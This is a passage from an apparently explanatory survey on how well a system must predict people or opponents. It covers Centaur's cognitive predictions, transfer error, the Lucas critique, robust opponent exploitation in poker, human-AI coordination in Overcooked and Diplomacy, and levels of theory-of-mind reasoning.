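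- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text said. Centaur mostly ignored it and again beat the cognitive models on all four.

Centaur's predictions were significantly worse after every change, so it uses the task to some extent. The third test is also weaker evidence than it looks. The people in the records never received the order to answer J, so Centaur had to ignore it to predict their answers correctly.

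The tests give more reason to doubt that Centaur could predict how people would react to different instructions. A person's past choices do contain information about them, and a system that will always have their recent history can reasonably use it. Relying on that history becomes a problem at the first decision in a new situation, when there is no history, or when the situation changes and the old pattern stops.

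Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on task changes that no person could adapt to. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story that Kritik Bakis republished, reports his finding that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a millisecond. Psych-101 includes a digit-recall experiment, but training on it evidently did not give Centaur a general limit on memory, which a designer could have supplied in one line.

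*Centaur: A model without a theory* also objects that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it. Binz accepted part of this in The New York Times (2025), saying that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes that it will serve as a benchmark for theories. For a system that only has to predict people, the lack of an explanation matters less than the 256-digit result, which shows that Centaur's predictions can fail outside its training data.

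### Predicting one choice and producing a whole sequence

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was then given the person's actual choice. A system that plans several steps ahead doesn't have those choices yet, so it has to feed each prediction back into the model as if it had happened. A model that predicts single steps well can do poorly when used this way.

Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. She starts on machine A, which pays more often until the odds reverse without warning at round 50. A few rounds later she switches to B for good. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to her repeating her last choice is wrong only about the round in which she switches, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to her choices is about 0.95. If the same model plays the game by itself, it has a 1% chance of switching in each round, whatever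 it wins. If it is playing A when the odds reverse, there is about a 90% chance that it will still be playing A ten rounds later.

Namazova and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. Centaur had predicted a simulated learner's choices well, but when it played a game of this kind by itself, it switched machines less clearly than the learner did, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted the learner's choices less accurately but switched more realistically. In a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, a specialised model beat Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

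The two research groups reached different conclusions from another slot-machine game, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the game by itself and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine in each round. They found neither the effect that having more rounds left has on people nor an improvement over time comparable to people's. Both results can be right, since two players can earn the same total through different choices, but a planner usually needs to predict the sequence of choices as well as the total.

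### Using a black box to improve a simple theory

A learned predictor can also show how much a simpler theory is missing. The completeness measure described earlier needs an estimate of the lowest achievable error, and a flexible model trained on enough data can provide one.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. They gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated a rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, in which people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert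 liked it. A new rule, still simple enough for a person to read, took a weighted average of the two considerations and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a much larger scale in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games with payoff tables. A neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading behavioural theories. The researchers then rebuilt the network around one such theory, but let two of the theory's quantities vary from game to game: how reliably people choose their best response, and how far they reason about the other player. This recovered most of the original network's advantage. Both quantities fall as games become more complex.

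In terms of noisy rationality, this means that $\beta$ should depend on the game. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than the other in both an easy and a hard game, and that $\beta$ is 3 in the easy game and 1 in the hard one. People choose the better option 95% of the time in the easy game and 73% in the hard one. A theory with a single $\beta$ fitted to both games predicts 84% for each, which is off by 11 percentage points both times. The theory was right that people respond noisily to payoffs but wrong that the noise is constant. The data revealed this mistake, and adding a little detail fixed most of it.

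### Taking a model somewhere else

Zhu and colleagues generated their games in one way, and the neural network's advantage applies to games like those. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) asked how well a model fitted in one *domain*, such as one group of people or one set of choices, predicts behaviour in another. They compared standard economic models of risk with black-box models, using data on the sure amounts that people would accept in place of a lottery.

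Their measure, *transfer error*, is a model's prediction error in a domain that contributed nothing to fitting it. It is useful to compare this with the error of the same model fitted in the new domain:

$$\text{deterioration} = \frac{\text{error in B when fitted in A}}{\text{error in B when fitted in B}}$$

Suppose a black-box model's error in domain B is 10 when it is fitted there and 25 when it is fitted in A, a deterioration factor of 2.5. An economic model's errors are 12 and 15, a factor of 1.25. The black box is then the better choice for someone with data from B, and the economic model is better for someone with data only from A. Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where black-box models were more accurate within a domain but economic models were more accurate across domains.

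This can happen when the new domain contains choices unlike any in the old one. Suppose people have priced lotteries with a 30% to 70% chance of winning £100, and on average priced them at 90% of the expected winnings. A common kind of black box, built from decision trees, treats a new case like the nearest ones it has seen. It therefore predicts about £27 for a 5% chance, the same price as for a 30% chance. A formula that takes 90% of the expected winnings predicts £4.50. People tend to overvalue small chances, so the formula's prediction will probably be too low, but it is likely to be much closer than the black box's.

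This seems to conflict with the slot-machine test, where Centaur transferred well and the cognitive model badly. The breadth of the training data is a plausible explanation. Centaur had learned from 160 experiments that resembled the new one in different ways, and it also had a language model's general knowledge. The driving study in the previous section fits this explanation, because its black-box model needed examples of a driver making room before it could predict that behaviour.

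Andrews and colleagues also show how to calculate a range that contains the transfer error in the next domain with a chosen probability. The guarantee applies only if the next domain is drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover a change that someone makes on purpose.

### More data under the old policy

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a pattern learned under one policy can fail when the policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. For example, economists had found that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But that pattern had formed while firms and workers expected inflation to stay low. If a government deliberately raised inflation,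 they would come to expect the higher rate and set wages and prices accordingly, and the reduction in unemployment would disappear.

Suppose a train fare is £3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is £60, and inspectors check 2% of passengers, so the expected fine is £1.20. Each passenger also feels some discomfort about cheating, which is worth between £0 and £6 to them, spread evenly. A passenger dodges the fare if

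$$60p + c < 3$$

where $p$ is the chance of inspection and $c$ is the discomfort. At $p$ = 0.02, everyone with $c$ below £1.80 dodges, which is 30% of passengers. A million recorded journeys would establish this figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The company then halves the inspections to save money. A predictor fitted to the records still expects 30%, but passengers with $c$ up to £2.40 now dodge, which is 40%. Ten million more journeys under the old policy would only make the predictor more certain of 30%.

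Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the policy changes, in this case the passengers' aims. An analyst who knew the rule and the even spread of discomfort could work out 40% without any data from the new policy. But the calculation relies on both assumptions. If most of the dodgers had forgotten to buy a ticket, the number of inspections would make little difference to them, and the black box's 30% would be nearly right.

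More data reduces chance error, as the pooling example at the start showed, so a model can make more distinctions. But it can't show how behaviour depends on something that never varied in the records. Binz and his colleagues plan to make Psych-101, their database of experiments, five times larger, which should help most where the new experiments differ from the old ones. They would also like to add participants' ages, personalities and social backgrounds, which the database mostly lacks. More choices from the same anonymous participants could not replace that information.

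The train company could get the variation it needs by randomly assigning different inspection rates to different lines. A black box trained on the results could learn how fare dodging responds to inspections, without anyone assuming why. But the trial would have to run long enough for passengers to notice the new rates. In the first week after the company halves inspections on a line, most passengers there still expect the old rate, so the data will show no effect.

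## How accurate a model of an opponent or partner must be to help

Predicting fare dodging helps the train company only if it leads to a better inspection policy. The effect of predictions on decisions is easy to measure in games, because a researcher can give a player a deliberately wrong model of its opponent and count how often the player still wins.

Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, ran this test in a simple war game. Each side starts with 100 units at one location on a map of eight to ten locations, and sends units along the connecting roads to capture the rest. Most opponents followed a short list of rules. Their main setting was how large an advantage they wanted before attacking, which ranged from simply having more units to outnumbering the defenders ten to one. A second setting determined when they retreated.

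Two planning programs used the models, and both worked by simulating possible futures:

- The *evolutionary planner* starts with a random sequence of up to four orders and simulates the result. It then changes the sequence at random and keeps the change if the result improves. After 50 attempts it carries out the first order in its best sequence.
- *Tree search* builds a branching record of possible orders and what could follow each one. It also runs 50 simulations, but it returns more often to orders that have scored well so far.

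The model supplies the enemy's moves in these simulations. A planner without a model assumes that the enemy will give no new orders.

### A hundred models of one opponent

In the first test, the real opponent was cautious and waited for odds of ten to one before attacking. Goodman and Lucas tried 100 models of it, combining ten values of the attack setting with ten of the retreat setting, and played 2,000 games with each model. The retreat setting made no significant difference, so a modeller could have ignored it. The attack setting made a large difference to the evolutionary planner's results. The planner gained from a model only when the model put the required odds at nine or ten to one. With any lower value, it would have won more often by assuming that the enemy would sit still. Tree search won more often with each of the 100 models than without a model.

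They also ran tournaments in which the opponents included other planners, with 500 games for each pairing. The two kinds of planner played in separate tournaments, so the table can't show which is stronger. The averages include games between identical programs, which count as 50%.

| Planner | Its model of the opponent | Wins against rule-followers | Wins against planners | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
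| Evolutionary | None | 59.3% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Evolutionary | Cautious rule-follower | 58.6% | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Tree search | None | 54.7% | 52.3% | 53.4% |
| Tree search | Cautious rule-follower | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Tree search | Another tree search | 53.0% | 55.9% | 54.5% |

The evolutionary planner did best overall with no model. It won between 51.1% and 53.9% of its games with the five rule-based models that Goodman and Lucas tried. Despite its success in the first test, tree search also did worse with a fixed rule-based model than with none, because its opponents now included planners that behaved nothing like the model. Tree search did best when it modelled the opponent inside its own search, as another player trying to win by the same method.

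From these figures we can roughly estimate how sure a player must be of its model before using it. When the opponent was the cautious rule-follower, the correct model raised the evolutionary planner's win rate by 3.8 percentage points, from 53.2% to 57.0%. Against other planners, the same model lowered the win rate by 5.1 points. If those were the only two possibilities, the model would be worth using only when the chance of facing the rule-follower was above about 57%. Tree search gained 7.0 points against the rule-follower and lost 5.6 against other planners, so its threshold is about 44%.

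Goodman and Lucas could explain only part of the difference between the planners. The evolutionary planner gives equal effort to all four orders in its sequence, so its plan may depend on enemy moves far in the future, while tree search concentrates on the first order. If this were the full explanation, a shorter sequence should make the evolutionary planner less sensitive to model errors. When they cut the sequence to one order, moderately wrong models became harmless, but very wrong ones were still harmful.

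The experiment had other limits. Each decision took one or two milliseconds, the planners played at the level of a good novice, and none of the models learned from the opponent's moves during a game. But the comparison favored the models, because every version got the same number of simulations even though using a model roughly doubled the time a planner took.

### The price of exploiting a habit

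Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who chooses all three equally often will average 0 against anyone, which is the equilibrium strategy. A player who knows about the habit can do better by always playing paper:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$$

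If the opponent has since switched to favouring scissors half the time, always playing paper averages −0.25. If the opponent has noticed the strategy and now always plays scissors, it averages −1. A player who expects the opponent either to keep the old habit or to always play scissors should therefore exploit the habit only if the chance that it continues is above 80%. The opponent may even have planned the change. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes opponents who play badly at first to invite exploitation and then take advantage of it.

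The best response is also the same however small the habit is. If the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is to play paper every time, which gains 0.01 per round on average and risks losing 1.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed a compromise called a *restricted Nash response*. They imagine meeting a new version of a familiar poker program and expecting it to play 75% of hands as before and the rest in an unknown new way. The method represents this expectation as a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play whatever does the most damage. The player then uses its equilibrium strategy for the modified game.

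Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, setting $p$ to 0.75 gives a strategy of playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. Rock breaks even against the opponent's current habit, and it wins if the opponent switches to scissors to beat paper. A simpler compromise is to toss a weighted coin before each round, playing paper on heads and using the balanced strategy on tails.

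| Strategy | Average gain if the habit continues | Worst possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always paper in two-thirds of rounds, balanced in the rest | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |

The restricted response gains as much as the coin toss at half the risk. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same worst-case loss can gain more against the modelled opponent. The restricted response is already the best strategy for the modified game as a whole. A strategy that gained more with the same worst-case loss would beat it in that game, because it would do better when the opponent followed the model and at least as well when the opponent was free.

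### Robust responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested this on two-player Texas Hold'em. They typically watched five million hands of a program's play, built a model from the frequencies of its actions and calculated a response to that model. The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The "all" columns average over eight opponents, including the one modelled.

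| Program modelled | Best response, against it | Best response, against all | Restricted response, against it | Restricted response, against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best response to A60 won a huge amount from A60 but lost 701 per hand to A80, nearly as much as it would have lost by folding every time. The restricted responses gave up much of the largest gains but won on average against the field. A program that approximated equilibrium and did not model its opponents averaged 56, about as much as the restricted responses, and lost to none of the other seven. Using a model was therefore most justified when the player had good reason to expect a particular weak opponent.

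No one can watch most opponents for five million hands. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled an over-aggressive program from varying numbers of games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the restricted response both riskier and less profitable against the real program. The model's predictions were guesses in situations where the program had never been observed, and the response exploited those guesses as if they were real weaknesses.

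Their solution, the *data-biased response*, gives each decision point its own level of trust. In one version it is

$$P_{\text{conf}} = P_{\max}\,\frac{n}{s+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the modeller has seen the opponent act at that point, $P_{\max}$ is the most it will ever trust the model, and $s$ controls how quickly trust grows. With $s = 1$ and $P_{\max} = 1$, trust is 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Where there are no observations it is zero, and the response prepares for the worst. In a similar version, where trust rose in a straight line over the first ten observations, a few hundred games brought very little extra profit but also hardly any extra risk. This answers the question of accuracy one decision at a time, so a player can exploit an opponent's well-documented opening bets and still play safely in rare situations.

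*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a method that calculates the most each new strategy could lose to a perfect opponent, and rejects the strategy before using it if that loss exceeds a budget. A bad model of the opponent can still reduce the player's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss past the budget. Li and Huang tested the method against 24 opponents at Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. It gained 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800 hands. A method that mixed in a full best response half the time gained 0.227, but could have lost 2.04 to a perfect opponent. Against an opponent that played badly and then switched to punishing the response, the method with a budget lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without one lost 1.25.

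Because the method played safely, it missed most of the possible profit. A player who knew each opponent's strategy exactly would have gained 1.169. The hardest opponents to exploit were those that deviated slightly from equilibrium in many places. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% can require about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation, but it comes up only tens of times in 800 hands. The method found something to exploit in 1 of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, and in 7 after 5,000.

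The programs that beat the best human poker players from the mid-2010s on mostly avoided this problem. Li and Huang attribute the programs' success to equilibrium play, which guarantees a minimum result without a model of any individual opponent. The guarantee holds in two-player zero-sum games because one player's loss is the other's gain, so an opponent's unexpected mistake can't bring the result below that minimum.

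### A partner's mistakes cost both players

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why the guarantee fails in cooperation. In a competitive game, a machine chooses a branch worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it chooses a branch worth 8 if its partner plays perfectly, and both get 1 when the partner doesn't. If the machine also had a safe option worth 5, it should choose the risky branch only when the chance that its partner plays perfectly is above 4/7, or about 57%. It therefore needs an estimate of how this partner, or at least people in general, will play.

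Even two perfect players can fail to cooperate if they follow different equilibria. When two cooks share a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, walking clockwise is a good plan only if the other cook does the same. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, a player can safely play its part of one equilibrium against an opponent playing its part of another.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve soup for a shared score. Some agents had learned by playing with copies of themselves, or with a small population of similar agents. They scored very well with each other but badly with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to move around it in one direction, and kept colliding with a human partner until the human gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two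 pots and waited there for soup while their partner filled the other.

Another agent learned to play by training with a crude model of human play. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and they used half of them to train a behaviour-cloning network. The network sometimes walked into things repeatedly, so they made it take a random action whenever it got stuck. In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with this model scored higher than the other agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, the agent and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

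The result depends on the researchers' decision to exclude games in which people were testing the machine instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance. The model also predicted people poorly in the two kitchens where it didn't help. Still, it predicted them much better than the self-play agents' implicit assumption that everyone played like them.

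As in the war game, the accuracy needed depended on the planner. Carroll and colleagues gave the same kind of crude model to a program that searched for the best plan at each step. The program worked well when its model matched its simulated partner exactly. When the model was slightly wrong, the program and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The agent that had learned by practice coped better with the same error, probably in part because its practice partner acted somewhat randomly, while the search program assumed its partner would always take the most likely action.

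Later researchers tried replacing the human model with a wide range of artificial partners. This works only if the partners' preferences include those that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human player who prefers to cook with tomatoes. The agent had trained with varied partners, but all of them were trying to get the highest score. It ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 users scored higher on average in the ring-shaped kitchen with an agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions than with an expert human partner. Both approaches require a good idea of how people differ, but not an accurate model of any one person.

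### Human-like play in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances to control Europe, so each needs to predict both rivals and allies. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), by researchers at Facebook, describes an agent that learned to play a version without negotiation entirely through self-play. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games, which suggests that an agent can play well among copies of itself and still fail to find allies among other agents.

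The solution was to keep the agent's play, and its predictions of others, close to human play. The same group, by then part of Meta, described the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). In its basic form, the probability of an action is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is how often people would choose the action, according to a model trained on recorded games, $Q(a)$ is its expected score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly human habits count. Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time, but the second is worth 1 more. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives the second move a probability of 23%, and at $\lambda = 0.25$ it gives 86%. This is noisy rationality with a starting point learned from behaviour, so it combines two of the four views. Goals explain why people leave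 their habits when enough is at stake, and data supply the habits.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of the agent had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero (2022) added negotiation in ordinary language and scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. These systems succeeded with a model of how people in general play, which is much less detailed than a profile of each opponent but much more detailed than an equilibrium calculated without human data.

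### Learning about a partner during play

A model of people in general can't predict which way a particular cook will walk. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, trained a network to work this out from recent games. They created 36 simulated partners with different hidden preferences, such as avoiding dishes, and trained a second agent to be the best response to each. The network learned to predict the second agent's next action from past games between the pair. With a new partner, it uses their last five games together to choose its actions, without further training.

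The benefit depended on how closely the players had to coordinate. In an *Overcooked* kitchen where the two cooks could work separately, the network scored 129, while an agent that was trained on a varied population and didn't use past games in this way scored 134. In a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes, the network scored 46 and the best alternative scored 30. When a simulated partner suddenly changed its preferences, the network recovered within six games. It performed worse when given more than five games of history, apparently because the older games no longer reflected how the pair played.

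Wang and colleagues also had 36 people play with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen with a single recipe. The network averaged the highest score, 63.5 against 53.0 for the next best, although the uncertainty was large. Half the participants chose it as their favourite partner. The agent trained on a varied population scored lowest with people, at 40.5, even though it had slightly outscored the network with simulated partners in the same kitchen. Scores with simulated partners were evidently a poor guide to which agent would play well with people.

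Language models can also pick up a partner's habits from a conversation or a record of play, but they may not act on what they learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a player who correctly predicts rock but plays scissors, and so loses every round despite a perfectly accurate model of the opponent. In *EnactToM* (2026), language models answered questions about what other agents believed and also had to coordinate with them. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. *Position* (2024) reports the opposite for one trained model, which adapted to other players better than it could predict them. A test of predictions alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model will play.

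### When knowing the other player prevents cooperation

Accurate knowledge of another agent can also change what both agents learn to do. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and the rest against simple programs that cooperated with a fixed probability for each outcome of the previous round. The agents had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate with one another.

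When the researchers instead told each agent at the start which fixed program it faced, or that it faced another learner, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues traced the difference to whether the agents had to learn about their opponents during the game. An agent that doesn't know its opponent has to adapt to what it observes, which lets the opponent influence it. A second agent trained against such an adapter learned to *extort* it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to adapt this way, so neither player can gain by influencing the other.

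The agents were small networks playing one simple game, so the result doesn't show that ignorance is generally useful. In the war game, a correct model helped because the opponent's rules stayed the same whatever the planner knew about them. In the simple game, each player's behaviour developed in response to how the other learned.

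## How many levels of "I think that you think" are worth modelling

A player who adapts to an opponent gives that opponent a reason to model the player in return. Each can then keep modelling the other's models indefinitely, so a designer has to decide how many levels to model.

Psychologists call these levels *orders* of theory of mind. A zero-order agent predicts others' actions from their past behaviour, without attributing mental states to them. A first-order agent attributes beliefs and goals to others, as an AI system does when it works out what its grader believes. A second-order agent also considers that others may be attributing beliefs and goals, like a driver who thinks a pedestrian believes the driver hasn't seen her.

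Game theorists count steps of reasoning instead. In the *level-k* model, which Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, define formally, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering anyone else, such as choosing at random. A player at level $k$ plays the best response to the belief that everyone else is at level $k-1$:

$$s^k = BR(s^{k-1})$$

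Levels are numbered one higher than orders of theory of mind, because a level-1 player responds to behaviour that involves no reasoning, much as a zero-order agent does. Level 2 corresponds roughly to first-order theory of mind, and level 3 to second-order.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and guesses at higher levels approach 0, the only equilibrium.

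Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13. First-round guesses averaged 36.7, so the winning target was about 24.5. A level-2 guess would have missed it by 2.3, a level-1 guess by 8.8 and a level-3 guess by 9.7, so one step too many was slightly worse than one too few. Someone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have missed by 24.5, almost as much as someone who guessed 50, and nobody chose 0. In these sessions and in others that used half the average, nearly half the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond.

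Each group played four rounds, and the guesses fell towards the equilibrium of 0 because people started each round from a lower number. Nagel found that the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps, counting from the previous round's average. Two steps down from an average of 36.7 is 16.3, which is already close to a first-round level-3 guess.

When only two players try to guess two-thirds of the average of their guesses, it doesn't matter how many levels deep they reason. Two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, so a guess of 0 can't lose, and a player can work this out without modelling the opponent.

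### Allowing for a mixture of players

The level-k model gives every player an implausible belief, which is that all the others reason exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that a player who takes $k$ steps expects a mixture of everyone who takes fewer:

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

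Here $f(k)$ is the fraction of players who take $k$ steps of reasoning, $\tau$ is the average number of steps, and $g_k(h)$ is the share of $h$-step players that a $k$-step player expects to meet. Players know the relative proportions of those who take fewer steps than they do, but overlook anyone who takes as many or more. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

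With $\tau = 1.5$, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 20% take more. A two-step player expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to guess 33.3, for an overall average of 40, so she guesses 26.7. If everyone plays as the cognitive hierarchy model describes, the average is 33.5 and the target is 22.3.

| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
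| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The level-k guesses pass the target and keep going, so a player who reasons many steps ahead with this model does badly. The cognitive hierarchy guesses approach the target and stay there, so extra steps do no harm, but they soon become pointless, since the fifth moves the guess by less than half a point. Camerer and colleagues show that, in general, a player's beliefs about the population approach the truth as $k$ grows, and the benefit of thinking further disappears.

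### Agents that decide how deep to think

A player in the two-thirds game faces a crowd, but someone who plays repeatedly against one opponent can try to find out how deeply that opponent reasons. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, built simulated agents that do this.

Suppose both players in a game of rock-paper-scissors have mostly chosen paper. A zero-order agent expects his opponent to play paper, so he plays scissors. A first-order agent reasons that she has seen him play paper and will answer with scissors, so he plays rock. A second-order agent reasons that she expects him to answer her paper with scissors and will therefore play rock, so he plays paper.

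The agent doesn't know his opponent's order. He therefore makes a prediction with every order he is capable of, and keeps a confidence $c_k$ in each order from the first upwards. After each round he updates it:

$$c_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,c_k + \lambda & \text{if order } k \text{ was right and every order from 1 to } k-1 \text{ was wrong} \\ c_k & \text{if order } k \text{ was right but so was one of those lower orders} \\ (1-\lambda)\,c_k & \text{if order } k \text{ was wrong} \end{cases}$$

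The learning speed $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives the latest round. The second line stops him from attributing more depth of reasoning to his opponent than he needs to explain her play.

In one of their examples, an agent estimates from past play that his opponent will choose rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, which favours playing paper. But using first-order reasoning, he predicts with confidence 0.9 that she will play paper. He multiplies the old probabilities by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to paper, which gives 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02, so he plays scissors. If $\lambda$, the weight he gives to the latest result, is 0.6, his confidence rises to 0.96 if she does play paper and drops to 0.36 if she doesn't.

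The agents played four games. The first was ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The second had five options, each of which loses to exactly one other. The third also had five options, but each loses to two others, which makes a player's response harder to predict. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses one per round. The higher token wins the round, so a player who uses the 5 early is weaker later.

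First-order agents clearly beat zero-order opponents, and second-order agents generally beat first-order ones. The main exception was the third game, where second-order agents that learned slowly lost to first-order opponents. Third-order agents gained very little from the extra order. Scores at Limited Bidding ranged from −1 to 1, and a third-order agent averaged more than 0.1 only against a second-order opponent that never learned. A fourth order gave no advantage in that game. In the first two games, fourth-order agents beat third-order opponents only when they learned faster.

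Ordinary rock-paper-scissors allows only three predictions, so higher-order agents might have had no new ones to make. The five-option games tested this, and the third-order agent's advantage over a second-order opponent remained small in the version where each option loses to one other.

De Weerd and colleagues attribute the result to how the opponent learns. A third-order agent and a second-order opponent both start with zero-order play. As first-order predictions prove accurate, each switches to first-order play, and then to second-order play for the same reason. The opponent can't predict a second-order player, because that takes third-order reasoning. All its predictions fail, so its confidence in them falls and it gradually returns to zero-order play. The third-order agent tries to exploit this with first-order play, but the opponent can recognise first-order play, so its confidence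 rises again. The agent can always model the opponent, but the opponent keeps changing how it plays before the agent can benefit much.

Agents did about as well against opponents two or more orders below them as against opponents one order below, since they could detect the simpler play and respond at the right order. In further simulations of rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past moves than from modelling her mind, but in Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits that memory could not replace.

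### Negotiating on a changing board

The same researchers later found a setting in which a third order did help. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), three agents start in the middle of a board of coloured tiles and try to reach different goals. To step onto a tile, an agent must hand in a chip of the same colour. Two of the agents, the negotiators, each offer to swap chips with the third, the responder, which accepts the offer that helps it more or rejects both. The agents played 1,000 practice games before one that counted, and the researchers repeated this 5,000 times.

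When the board, chips and goals never changed, a zero-order negotiator gained an average of 14.8 points against a zero-order rival, and a first-order negotiator gained 16.8. The zero-order agent had already learned from practice which offers the responder would accept, so modelling the responder's goals added only 2 points.

When everything changed in each game, the zero-order negotiator gained nothing and the first-order one gained 22.0. This was partly because the zero-order negotiator was so simple. It learned about each board separately, and there were 5²⁵ possible boards. It also initially believed that the responder would accept anything, so it kept asking for all her chips. A learner that could generalise from one board to another, as the neural networks described earlier do, might have closed much of the gap without modelling anyone's goals.

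Second- and third-order reasoning brought further gains on both fixed and changing boards when the rival also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning did not. Unpredictability therefore mainly increased the value of first-order reasoning. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* cites this study as evidence that higher orders are harmful in simple settings, but on the fixed board they added a little to an agent's score against a given rival and did not lower it. The scores did not account for computing time.

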